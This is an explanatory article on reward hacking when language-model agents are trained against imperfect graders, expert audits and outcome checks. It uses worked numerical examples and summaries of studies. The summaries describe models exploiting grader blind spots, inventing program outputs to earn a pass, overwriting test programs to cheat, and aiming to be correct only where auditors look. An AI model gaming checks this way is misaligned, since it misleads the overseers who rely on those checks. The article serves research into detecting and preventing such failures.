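# Whether expert audits and outcome checks stay reliable once AI agents are trained on them

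## Cheap graders, stronger labels and the two uses for them

Reinforcement learning is a stage of AI training in which a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out long tasks such as fixing software or researching a question. Training needs a huge number of scores, so developers usually get them cheaply, from a program that checks the final answer or a second AI model that grades the work. These graders make mistakes, so developers often also keep a small supply of better verdicts from experts who review the work closely or from checks of later real-world outcomes.

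An expert's verdicts may be more accurate than a cheap grader's only until a team trains on them. The comparison that showed the expert was right more often used ordinary outputs. Once the expert's verdicts become the reward, training starts to produce outputs because the expert approved similar ones, and nobody has yet measured how accurate the expert is on those.

### How a grader trains an agent

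In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a team trains an agent to write technical reports. A client might ask why a pumping station keeps losing pressure, and the agent reads the maintenance logs, runs calculations and writes a conclusion with sources. Each attempt at a request is an episode. A round of training has 10,000 episodes, and a cheap AI grader scores all of them. The team can also afford 1,000 expert audits at $200 each, or $200,000 in total, which is enough for a close reading of at most one in ten reports from a single round. Auditing the whole round would cost $2 million.

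The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses or actions. Given the pumping-station request, the policy might compare the logs with the sensor data in half of its attempts and skip that step in the other half, and training changes those probabilities.

The *training grader* is whatever scores the agent's work and supplies the reward during training. For the invented team, this is the cheap AI grader, while for a coding agent it might be a set of software tests. Researchers often call the grader a verifier, and they call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verdict comes from an automatic check.

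One widely used recipe, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as group relative policy optimization, compares each response with others to the same request. The policy writes several reports on the pumping station. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for every report:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four reports score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The update makes reports like the first two more likely and reports like the last two less likely. If all four had scored 0.6, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

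That formula has no term for whether a report is correct, so a report that scores 0.9 because it is right gets the same push as one that scores 0.9 because the grader missed a mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that when graders only pass or fail, the method amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

### Proxies and errors

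The team wants reports that are correct and useful to the client. It can't put that in a formula, so it trains on the grader's score, a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for what the developers want. Even very strict graders are proxies. A computer-checked proof establishes a formal statement beyond doubt, but Gupta and Joshi note that the statement may not capture the problem the developers had in mind.

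*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward while the intended result stalls or gets worse. For example, an agent is reward hacking if its reports cite more and more sources and the grader's scores climb, but its conclusions are no sounder than before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts only cases in which the true objective deteriorates. A stall should count too, because the training that raised the score was then wasted. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using fixed rules rather than learned graders for reasoning tasks, because policies had hacked learned graders in large training runs.

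The basic unit of reward hacking is the *accepted error*, a wrong response that a label source marks as right (a false positive, in statistical terms). An example is a report that attributes a fault to the wrong valve but still gets a pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines the *hacked share* as the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong.

The hacked share matters more than the pass rate because the pass rate can rise while the number of correct reports falls. Suppose the invented team's grader passes 6,000 of 10,000 reports in the first round, and 600 of those are wrong, a hacked share of 10%. A few rounds later it passes 8,000, of which 2,800 are wrong, a hacked share of 35%. The training curve would show the pass rate rising from 60% to 80%, but the number of correct reports has fallen from 5,400 to 5,200. Moya and colleagues show that the quantity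 training maximizes depends only on the total that passes, so the reward doesn't distinguish correct passed reports from wrong ones. To see the split, the team needs verdicts from a source other than the grader.

Some accepted errors do much more harm than others. One grader might pass one wrong report in fifty purely by chance, and the agent has no way to produce more of these on purpose. Another might pass nearly any report with an appendix titled "Verification", which the agent can write every time. This second kind is an *exploitable error*, meaning an accepted error that the agent can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The definition follows Gupta and Joshi. Frequency matters because a flaw that the agent never stumbles on earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it.

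Pass rates and false positives suit graders that give a yes or a no. Many graders give a score instead, and for these the more useful number is the *selection error*, the probability that a label source ranks the worse of two responses higher. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) computes it over pairs that differ in true quality and counts a tie as half an error. If the team takes 100 such pairs of reports, and the grader ranks the worse report higher in 12 pairs and ties in 6, its selection error is 15%. A grader that gives everything the same score has a selection error of 50%, the same as choosing at random. The paper calls a grader optimistic where it scores work above its true value and pessimistic where it scores work below it. For example, a grader that gives full marks to a padded report is optimistic about padding.

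### Stronger label sources

A *stronger label source* gives more accurate verdicts than the usual training grader on the outputs where the two were compared. The definition covers only those outputs. For the invented team, the expert panel counts as stronger if it caught more of the wrong reports in a trial batch than the cheap grader did.

Most stronger labels come from one of two places. An *expert audit* is a verdict by a skilled person or panel that examines the work closely, and it costs much more than the training grader. The team's auditors open the cited sources and rerun the main calculation. Moya and colleagues assume in their mathematics that an audit reveals whether a response is truly correct. That simplification is reasonable for a proof, but a tired engineer auditing a fortieth report may make mistakes. An *outcome check* is a verdict based on what happened, such as whether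 hidden tests passed, how a forecast resolved or whether a product sold. If the report recommends replacing a valve, the outcome check is whether the station holds pressure afterwards. That takes months, and the station can also hold pressure for reasons unrelated to the report.

Researchers evaluate a training grader by comparing it with a *reference judge*, which they treat as closer to the truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three leading AI models from different companies as its reference. The panel never supplies any reward, and the paper describes it as a stronger reference rather than ground truth. That caution is right, and it applies to human panels too.

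### Goodhart's law and the open question

Goodhart's law goes back to a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, and its usual wording is that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams, where marks track knowledge until the incentive to get high marks is strong enough that some students cheat. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the usual wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about inspections of British universities, which observes that audit "does more than monitor". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Of the four variants it describes, the "extremal" one fits trained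 agents best. In that variant, hard selection for a high score pushes a system into a region where the relationship measured on ordinary cases no longer holds. Goodhart's law doesn't always hold, however. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that optimizing a proxy can drive the goal to its minimum under some assumptions about the error, and that the goal keeps rising under others.

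So Goodhart's law is a reason to worry about expert audits and outcome checks, but it doesn't establish how much to worry. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small worked example of how a source can look accurate and still be a bad target. In it, a model has three possible outputs for a request, two with a probability of 49% each and one with a probability of 2%. The reward depends partly on quality and partly on a feature unrelated to quality.

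| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

This reward looks accurate when tested on the model's ordinary outputs. When two different outputs are drawn at random, the reward puts them in the wrong order only about 7.5% of the time, because the third output rarely appears. But the third output has the highest reward, so a policy that maximizes the reward will produce it every time. Average acceptability will then drop from 0.743 to 0.4, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

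Published accuracy figures mostly come from early in this process, when graders look more accurate. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all the error rates in their survey describe a fixed set of outputs, whereas the outputs a grader sees during training keep changing. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, chose their weak and strong training graders by checking agreement with the panel on answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. That's a sensible way to choose a grader, but it doesn't show how well the grader will judge later answers. The same limitation applies to a human expert whose record comes from reports that nobody had optimized for that expert's approval.

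### Two uses for one label

A team can use a trusted label as reward, so that the expert's verdict on a report directly shifts the policy, or it can keep it as a *held-out label*, used only to measure the agent. If experts audit 200 reports from the latest round and none of those verdicts reach the training algorithm, the team has 200 held-out labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments for any system trained on a learned grader, on the grounds that a high score from that grader isn't enough.

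The same label can't reliably serve both uses, because using a verdict as reward moves the policy toward whatever earned it. When the agent later does well by that verdict, either its reports have improved or it has learned what gets past the auditor, and the verdict is equally consistent with both. Overfitting, where a model does well on the examples it trained on and worse on new ones, is a simpler version of this problem long known in machine learning. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

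Fresh audits from the same experts help with overfitting, since the agent hasn't trained on those verdicts, but they don't help with the experts' blind spots. Suppose the auditors never check the raw maintenance logs, and training on their verdicts has produced an agent that leaves out awkward log entries. The same auditors will pass a new batch of reports because they still don't open the logs. Poor results on the audits an agent trained on still show that it hasn't learned to write good reports, but good results are no longer reliable evidence that it has.

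Held-out labels can also be used to check for *goal misgeneralization*, which can occur even when the reward contains no mistakes. It means learning an aim that fits the training episodes but differs from the intended one elsewhere. Suppose the auditors judged every training report correctly and looked everywhere that mattered. The aims "write a correct report" and "write a report that is correct wherever an auditor will look" would then have earned identical rewards, so the training reward can't show which one the agent learned. The two aims lead to different behavior when the agent writes for a client who has no auditor.

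The invented team has 1,000 audits and can't spend most of them twice. It has to settle the following, in roughly this order:

1. Which of the auditors' mistakes could training turn into habits, and which are harmless?
2. How should the team test the auditors before their verdicts become the reward?
3. Would a stronger AI judge or a more detailed scoring rubric be good enough, for less money?
4. If not, should expert verdicts set the reward, or real outcomes such as whether the pumping station holds pressure?
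5. Will an agent that trains on audits aim for correct reports, or for reports that auditors pass?
6. How can the team combine a few hundred audits with 10,000 cheap scores in one training run?
7. How many of the 1,000 audits should stay out of training altogether?
8. How can the team keep those held-out audits informative from round to round, and what should it do when they show the agent getting worse?

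## How training turns a label source's errors into behaviour

The invented team's auditors will make mistakes, as will any other label source. Some of those mistakes become habits of the trained agent, while others barely affect its behaviour. Whether mistakes become habits depends less on how many the source makes than on how the training update uses them.

### Correct responses and accepted errors earn the same reward

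Moya and colleagues assume that the label source accepts every correct response, so each report the policy might write about the pumping station is correct, an accepted error or a rejected error. They write p_G for the probability of a correct response and p_H for the probability of an accepted error. The total probability of acceptance is then p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H ÷ p.

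With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, the expected reward is p whatever the value of q, and q can't be worked out from the rest of the training log either. To prove this, Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds, one where every passing response is correct and one where some are wrong. Training starts in both with the same model, label source and random choices. The first request is the same, so the response, verdict and update are the same, and so on to the end of the run. The logs are therefore identical, and no monitor that uses only the log can tell the worlds apart. More verdicts from the same source wouldn't help, but someone who understands pumping stations could rule out one of the worlds by reading a few reports.

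### When the hacked share grows

The reward is indifferent to the split, but the split can still move. Any change to a model's parameters that makes one response likelier also shifts the others. Moya and colleagues study this with gradient flow, an idealized version of training in which the parameters move continuously in whatever direction raises the expected reward fastest. Acceptance never falls under gradient flow. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), and it changes at the rate

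dp_G/dt = (1 − q) × dp/dt − p × dq/dt

The term with dp/dt is the gain from more responses passing, and the term with dq/dt is the loss from a worse mix among those that pass. By the paper's Proposition 3.1, training raises the reward while lowering correctness at some point in the run if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some point.

The invented team's earlier figures illustrate the two terms. Acceptance rose from 60% to 80% of 10,000 reports, and the hacked share rose from 10% to 35%. Averaged over that stretch, the extra acceptance added 1,550 correct reports and the worse mix removed 1,750, a net loss of 200. Had the hacked share stopped at 25%, the team would have gained 600 correct reports even though the share of wrong reports among the passes had more than doubled, so a rising hacked share is a bad sign but doesn't by itself mean that the agent is getting worse.

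Proposition 3.2 gives the condition for the hacked share to rise. For each group of responses, let s be the gradient of the log of that group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group likelier fastest. Write s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. It's easiest to follow the log odds z = log(p_H ÷ p_G), which go up exactly when q goes up:

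dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The dot denotes an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The hacked share grows when the sum in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² the *hack bias*. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so if 30% of passes are hacked, wrong responses get 30% of the weight given to passing responses. The bias is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions s_H and s_G stay the same, so hacking can lead to more hacking.

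The inner product is the *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct ones. For example, if passing reports tend to be confident and well organized, and the wrong reports that get past the auditors are the most confident and best organized, then the agent learns these traits from correct reports and becomes even more likely to produce the wrong ones. Leakage can also be negative. If correct reports pass because the agent compared the logs with the sensor data, and the accepted errors skipped that step, then rewarding the step makes those errors less likely. When the negative leakage is larger than the bias, the hacked share shrinks.

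The simplest case has one request, one response in each group and a separate adjustable number (a logit) for each response. The condition then reduces to dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so whichever passing response is more common increases its lead.

The starting mix mattered in their simulations too. When they trained simple policies on one-step choice problems, correctness improved from a starting hacked share of 10%, improved and then declined from 30%, and declined throughout from 50%. They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last two digits, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected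 ones. After 20 rounds of training on the grader alone, 99.4% of its test responses passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Accepted errors probably took over because copying a hint is easier to learn than applying the rules, since they had no head start over correct responses in the mixture. The result shows that the process can go this far, but the researchers built the task to be hackable, so it may not be typical.

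### Easy and hard tasks

A label source that rarely makes mistakes can still teach an agent mostly mistakes if the tasks are hard enough. In another invented example, a policy attempts 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and gets 60% of the easy tasks and 0.1% of the hard ones right. In each group, 1% of its responses are wrong answers that the source accepts. Training then raises the acceptance rate to 100% without changing the ratio of correct responses to accepted errors in either group.

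| | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before training | 600 | 10 | 390 | 1.6% |
| Hard, before training | 1 | 10 | 989 | 91% |
| Both, before training | 601 | 20 | 1,379 | 3.2% |
| Easy, after training | 984 | 16 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Hard, after training | 91 | 909 | 0 | 91% |
| Both, after training | 1,075 | 925 | 0 | 46% |

At the start, the source accepts 20 of 1,399 wrong answers, or about 1.4%. This error rate is low, but almost all answers to the hard tasks are wrong, so the source still accepts ten wrong answers there for every right one.

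The hacked share stays the same within each type of task. The overall share rises because hard tasks account for under 2% of the passes at the start of training and half of them at the end. Training also raises the number of tasks the policy gets right from 601 to 1,075, but the proportion of its passes that are wrong rises from about one in thirty to nearly one in two.

The assumption of a fixed ratio has a theoretical basis. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that under group relative policy optimization with pass/fail rewards and this penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of every passing response by the same factor. If one passing response starts out ten times as likely as another, it stays ten times as likely.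 The weaker the penalty, the closer the acceptance rate gets to 100%.

Without the penalty, theory suggests a more lopsided outcome. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that when several correct solutions earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start ends up with all the probability. The result covers only correct solutions, but the same logic should apply to a wrong answer that always passes, because it earns the same reward. The hacked share would then go to 0% on easy tasks and 100% on hard ones, or 50% on the even mix. Which theory is right makes little difference in this example.

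The update also favours passes on hard tasks, where most passes are wrong. With pass/fail rewards, Mroueh's formula for the advantage of a passing response is √((1 − p) ÷ p), which is about 0.8 on the easy tasks and 9.5 on the hard ones. A pass on a hard task therefore gets about twelve times the advantage, and ten of every eleven such passes are wrong. In practice, sampling slows this process but doesn't change its direction. If the algorithm compares eight responses at a time, only about one group in twelve on a hard task contains any pass, and a group with a single pass gives it an advantage of about 2.6. Groups with no passes produce no update.

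The example treats easy and hard tasks as separate, but a real model uses the same parameters for both. This could change the direction of the result, because what the model learns on easy tasks might raise its success rate on hard ones before the accepted errors dominate its behaviour.

### Random and systematic errors

The same 1.4% would do little harm if the errors were random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error *random* if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. An error is *systematic* if that chance also depends on the request or on something else in the response, as when a source passes any answer that contains a certain word.

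Suppose the source's mistakes on the hard tasks were random, so that every wrong answer had a 1% chance of passing. In 1,000 attempts, about ten wrong answers would still pass, along with one correct answer. But a different ten would pass in the next 1,000 attempts, while the correct answer would pass every time. A given wrong answer would get an average reward of 0.01 and the correct answer would get 1, so over many rounds training would favour the correct answer. The policy also couldn't learn to trigger the errors, because the wrong answers that passed would have nothing in common.

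For random errors, one number predicts the direction of learning:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong responses that pass, and the false-negative rate is the fraction of correct responses that fail. The average reward is 1 minus the false-negative rate for a correct response and the false-positive rate for a wrong one. The difference between these averages is J, which statisticians call Youden's index. A source that passes 20% of wrong responses and fails 10% of correct ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

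Rad and colleagues prove that in their model of training, accuracy climbs toward 100% whenever J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and falls toward zero when J is negative. As long as J is above zero, noise only slows training. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially flipped rewards, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J dropped below zero.

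Real training runs are finite, however, so slower learning often means a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report from the same experiments that at J = 0.3 the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Random errors also harm some models much more than others. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of math problems, close to the 75.85% it reached with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4 and in theory the errors should only have slowed learning.

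When errors are systematic, J measured before training can be badly misleading. In the example with easy and hard tasks, J starts at about 0.99, which is nearly perfect, but the trained policy is still wrong on 91% of the hard tasks. This happens because the policy changes which wrong answers it gives during training. By the end, all its wrong answers pass, so the false-positive rate is 100%, J is zero and the policy has nothing left to learn from.

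Expert audits can contain both random and systematic errors. An auditor who occasionally misreads a number makes nearly random errors, while one who never opens the maintenance logs makes systematic ones. Fatigue can also cause systematic errors. If tired auditors skim long reports, an agent can get wrong reports through by making them longer.

### Which systematic errors a policy learns to use

Egashira and colleagues took a grader that was always right and planted one kind of error at a time. The task was to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which began at around 20% correct, and trained each for up to 500 steps. Because they still had the original grader, they could follow the models' true accuracy throughout. This is how often the trained models got new problems right on a single attempt:

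| What the grader got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Failed half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passed half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passed answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passed anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passed anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

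Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors caused a delay. Accepting near misses caused a plateau, because within about 50 steps nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, which left little to learn from. Accuracy collapsed when the trigger word was "python".

The two trigger words had different effects because each came with different behavior. With "Certainly", the models opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed it with an invented output and gave that number as the answer, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up results.

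To measure this, the paper defines the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. Take all the responses that contain the trigger, score each with the perfect grader, convert the scores to advantages within each group and average them:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the trigger word appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is the average over those three answers, (1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3, or about −0.33. The word appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so rewarding it should do harm.

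Egashira and colleagues then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. How often the phrase appeared before training mattered as well as its conditional advantage, as these four cases show:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
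| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" was common and correlated with poor answers, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt over and over instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" correlated with equally poor answers but was half as common. Ordinary rewards for correct answers made it rarer before the model could come to rely on it, and accuracy ended close to that of a clean run. Phrases that correlated with good answers spread even when they were rare at first, and they led to plateaus. Frequency alone can determine the outcome. In another run, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the planted error had no effect on it.

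In other variations, the grader's error rate predicted the damage poorly. A grader that passed near misses on only one side of the true value accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that passed them on both sides, but it produced worse models, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to aim too high or too low. The damage also depended on how reliably a trick worked. When the word "python" earned a pass only 80% of the time, training was very slow but accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the word at all. An auditor who catches a trick half the time may therefore be much more useful than one who never catches it.

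Systematic false negatives did far less harm. A grader that failed every answer written in English mostly delayed training, because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The three outcomes also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the task was arithmetic and the researchers planted every error themselves, whereas a real expert's blind spots overlap and nobody has a list of them.

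### Errors that nobody planted

A real grader's errors can be milder. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 short Python problems. One set of runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs passed. The other used about a hundred tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had fixed the main analyses in advance.

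The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on that gap. Close to half of the disputed passes were wrong code, so training did reward buggy code. But such passes were as common in the first steps as later on, and the models were already writing the same wrong programs before training.

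This is milder than the example with easy and hard tasks would suggest. Training in that example continues until 100% acceptance, and 400 steps on short problems may stop well before that. The kind of error probably matters more. A bug that the tests miss on one problem usually doesn't help the agent on the next, whereas "python" earned a pass on every problem. For the invented team, an auditor who misunderstands one pump is less worrying than one who never checks the logs, because an agent can exploit that habit in every report.

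Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, similarly conclude that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable ones lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either have little effect or gradually lower accuracy. Wrong answer keys, for example, lower accuracy gradually. In one of the surveyed studies, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

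The survey also shows that an error can be harmless with one model but exploited by another that has seen a few examples of the exploit in earlier training. Khalifa and colleagues gave models a task in which they could overwrite the test program. Two of eight learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stalled. The researchers also prepared six models by training them to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of those six began cheating within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed.

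The evidence for these findings is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checks of their work. The central claim could also be circular, since it's easy to call an error exploitable after a model has exploited it. A team can avoid this problem by measuring conditional advantage and starting frequency before training, but it needs better verdicts than those of the source it is examining.

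Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory of exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. The growth condition from Moya and colleagues fills part of that gap for a fixed label source that gives only pass or fail labels. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a given model trait more common.

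### Scores with no upper limit

Before pass/fail rewards became common, developers trained chatbots on learned reward models, which imitate human ratings and, unlike pass/fail rewards, can give a score of any size. Developers relied on the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point, where the scores were fairly accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when that protection fails.

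Kwa and colleagues model the score as true value plus error, and their result depends on how often huge errors occur. An error has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding a given level shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model lets true value rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous average score while staying extremely close to the starting model and being no more useful than it, which they call *catastrophic Goodhart*.

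Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1 ÷ t². Outputs with an error above 1,000 then occur once in a million. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, for a KL penalty of about 0.09. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 in 0.1% of its outputs also gains at least 10 points on average, but its penalty is only about 0.01. More extreme errors therefore let a policy make the same gain with a smaller penalty, while it behaves normally in nearly all cases.

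When Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, so this failure probably didn't cause the problems in chatbot training at the time. It also can't occur when the score has an upper limit, so an auditor's pass or fail is safe from it, though not from errors the auditor accepts. Outcome checks may be vulnerable. If the reward is a product's revenue, a few freak successes can be worth more than thousands of ordinary results, and their size may have little to do with the quality of the work. Rewarding an agent with raw revenue could therefore bring the problem back, but capping the reward from any single outcome would prevent it.

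## Testing a label source before making it the reward

The invented team needs a better test of its auditors than their accuracy on ordinary reports. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 graders for robots, describes three ways to check a grader: comparing its verdicts with trusted ones on a fixed set of attempts, examining the policy it trains, and searching for attempts that it scores wrongly. Training a policy is the most direct test, but it uses up labels, and the result may come too late to prevent damage. To check a grader before training on it, a team has to rely on comparing and searching.

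### A more accurate checker can make little difference

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, built a small AI model that checks whether a final answer matches a reference answer. It was right 97.5% of the time on their test set, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used program that does the same job with fixed rules. They then trained two models with each checker as the reward and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0% with the AI checker and 72.2% with Math-Verify, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2% and 60.4%. Both models scored only 0.8 points higher with the AI checker, even though it was more than 30 points more accurate on the test set.

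The kind of mistake probably explains most of this. Math-Verify often rejects right answers because of their format, and the models trained on it learned to put every answer in the box it checks. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it seems fairly harmless, since the answer in the box still has to be right.

Accuracy can matter much more on other tasks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rules with AI checkers as rewards and found that a strong AI checker became highly important when answers were harder to verify. But accuracy can also be misleading. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI checkers beat rules on fixed sets of answers but were easy to hack during training, particularly when they had been fine-tuned for checking.

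A useful test therefore has to look at which mistakes a source makes and whether the agent could use them. For the invented team, it might go like this:

1. Collect reports from the agent as it is now.
2. Build pairs of reports in which the team knows which one is better, and include padded, incomplete and confidently wrong work.
3. Have the auditors score them, and measure how often they pass bad reports, fail good ones and prefer the worse of two. Check whether their scores run too high or too low.
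4. Search for other wrong reports that the auditors would pass.
5. Estimate how often the agent would produce each kind.

### Ten pairs of reports

The team can't use the auditors' own opinions to check their accuracy, so it tests them on reports with flaws it has added itself. It takes ten good reports by the current agent, all about stations where engineers have since found the fault, and writes a damaged version of each. It gives all twenty reports a true score out of 10. The auditors then score them mixed in with ordinary work, without knowing which ones are damaged.

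| Pair | Flaw in the worse report | True scores (better, worse) | Auditors' scores (better, worse) | Selection errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blames the wrong valve | 9, 2 | 9, 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Blames the wrong valve, very confidently | 8, 2 | 7, 4 | 0 |
| 3 | Mistake in the main calculation | 9, 4 | 9, 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Half the analysis missing | 8, 5 | 8, 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Half the analysis missing | 9, 5 | 8, 4 | 0 |
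| 6 | Conclusion without any reasoning | 8, 2 | 8, 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Padded with irrelevant sources | 8, 6 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| 8 | Padded with irrelevant sources | 9, 6 | 8, 8 | ½ |
| 9 | Awkward log entries left out | 8, 3 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| 10 | Awkward log entries left out | 9, 3 | 8, 8 | ½ |

The auditors preferred the worse report in two of the ten pairs and scored the reports equally in another two. Counting each tie as half an error, their selection error is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If 7 is the pass mark, they passed all ten good reports and four of the ten bad ones, which gives a false-negative rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 40%. Their scores were 0.45 points too high on average.

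The averages don't show that all the errors came from two flaws in the reports. The auditors scored padded reports 2 points too high and reports with missing log entries 5 points too high, but they handled wrong valves, bad arithmetic and missing analysis well. This is the most important result because both errors are systematic, so an agent could exploit them in every report.

Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, because three errors in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. With 30 errors in 100 pairs, the range would shrink to about 21% to 40%, but testing that many pairs would take 200 audits, a fifth of the team's supply, and cost $40,000. It would probably be better to use a few dozen more audits on padding and missing log entries alone.

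### An audit and the training runs that followed

The example's definition of selection error comes from Arunkumar and colleagues, who measured it for a set of flawed graders and then trained a model on each one. The model has to explain the decisions of an access-control gate, a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The gate considers ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the data includes passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all and work out the true score.

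For each decision, it finds every *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that stops doing so if any one of them is removed. The exact reward then depends on the features that the explanation cites:

- Precision is the fraction of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the fraction of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, using whichever reason it covers best.
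- The reward is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

Suppose an explanation cites all three features that determined the decision and five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is about 0.55.

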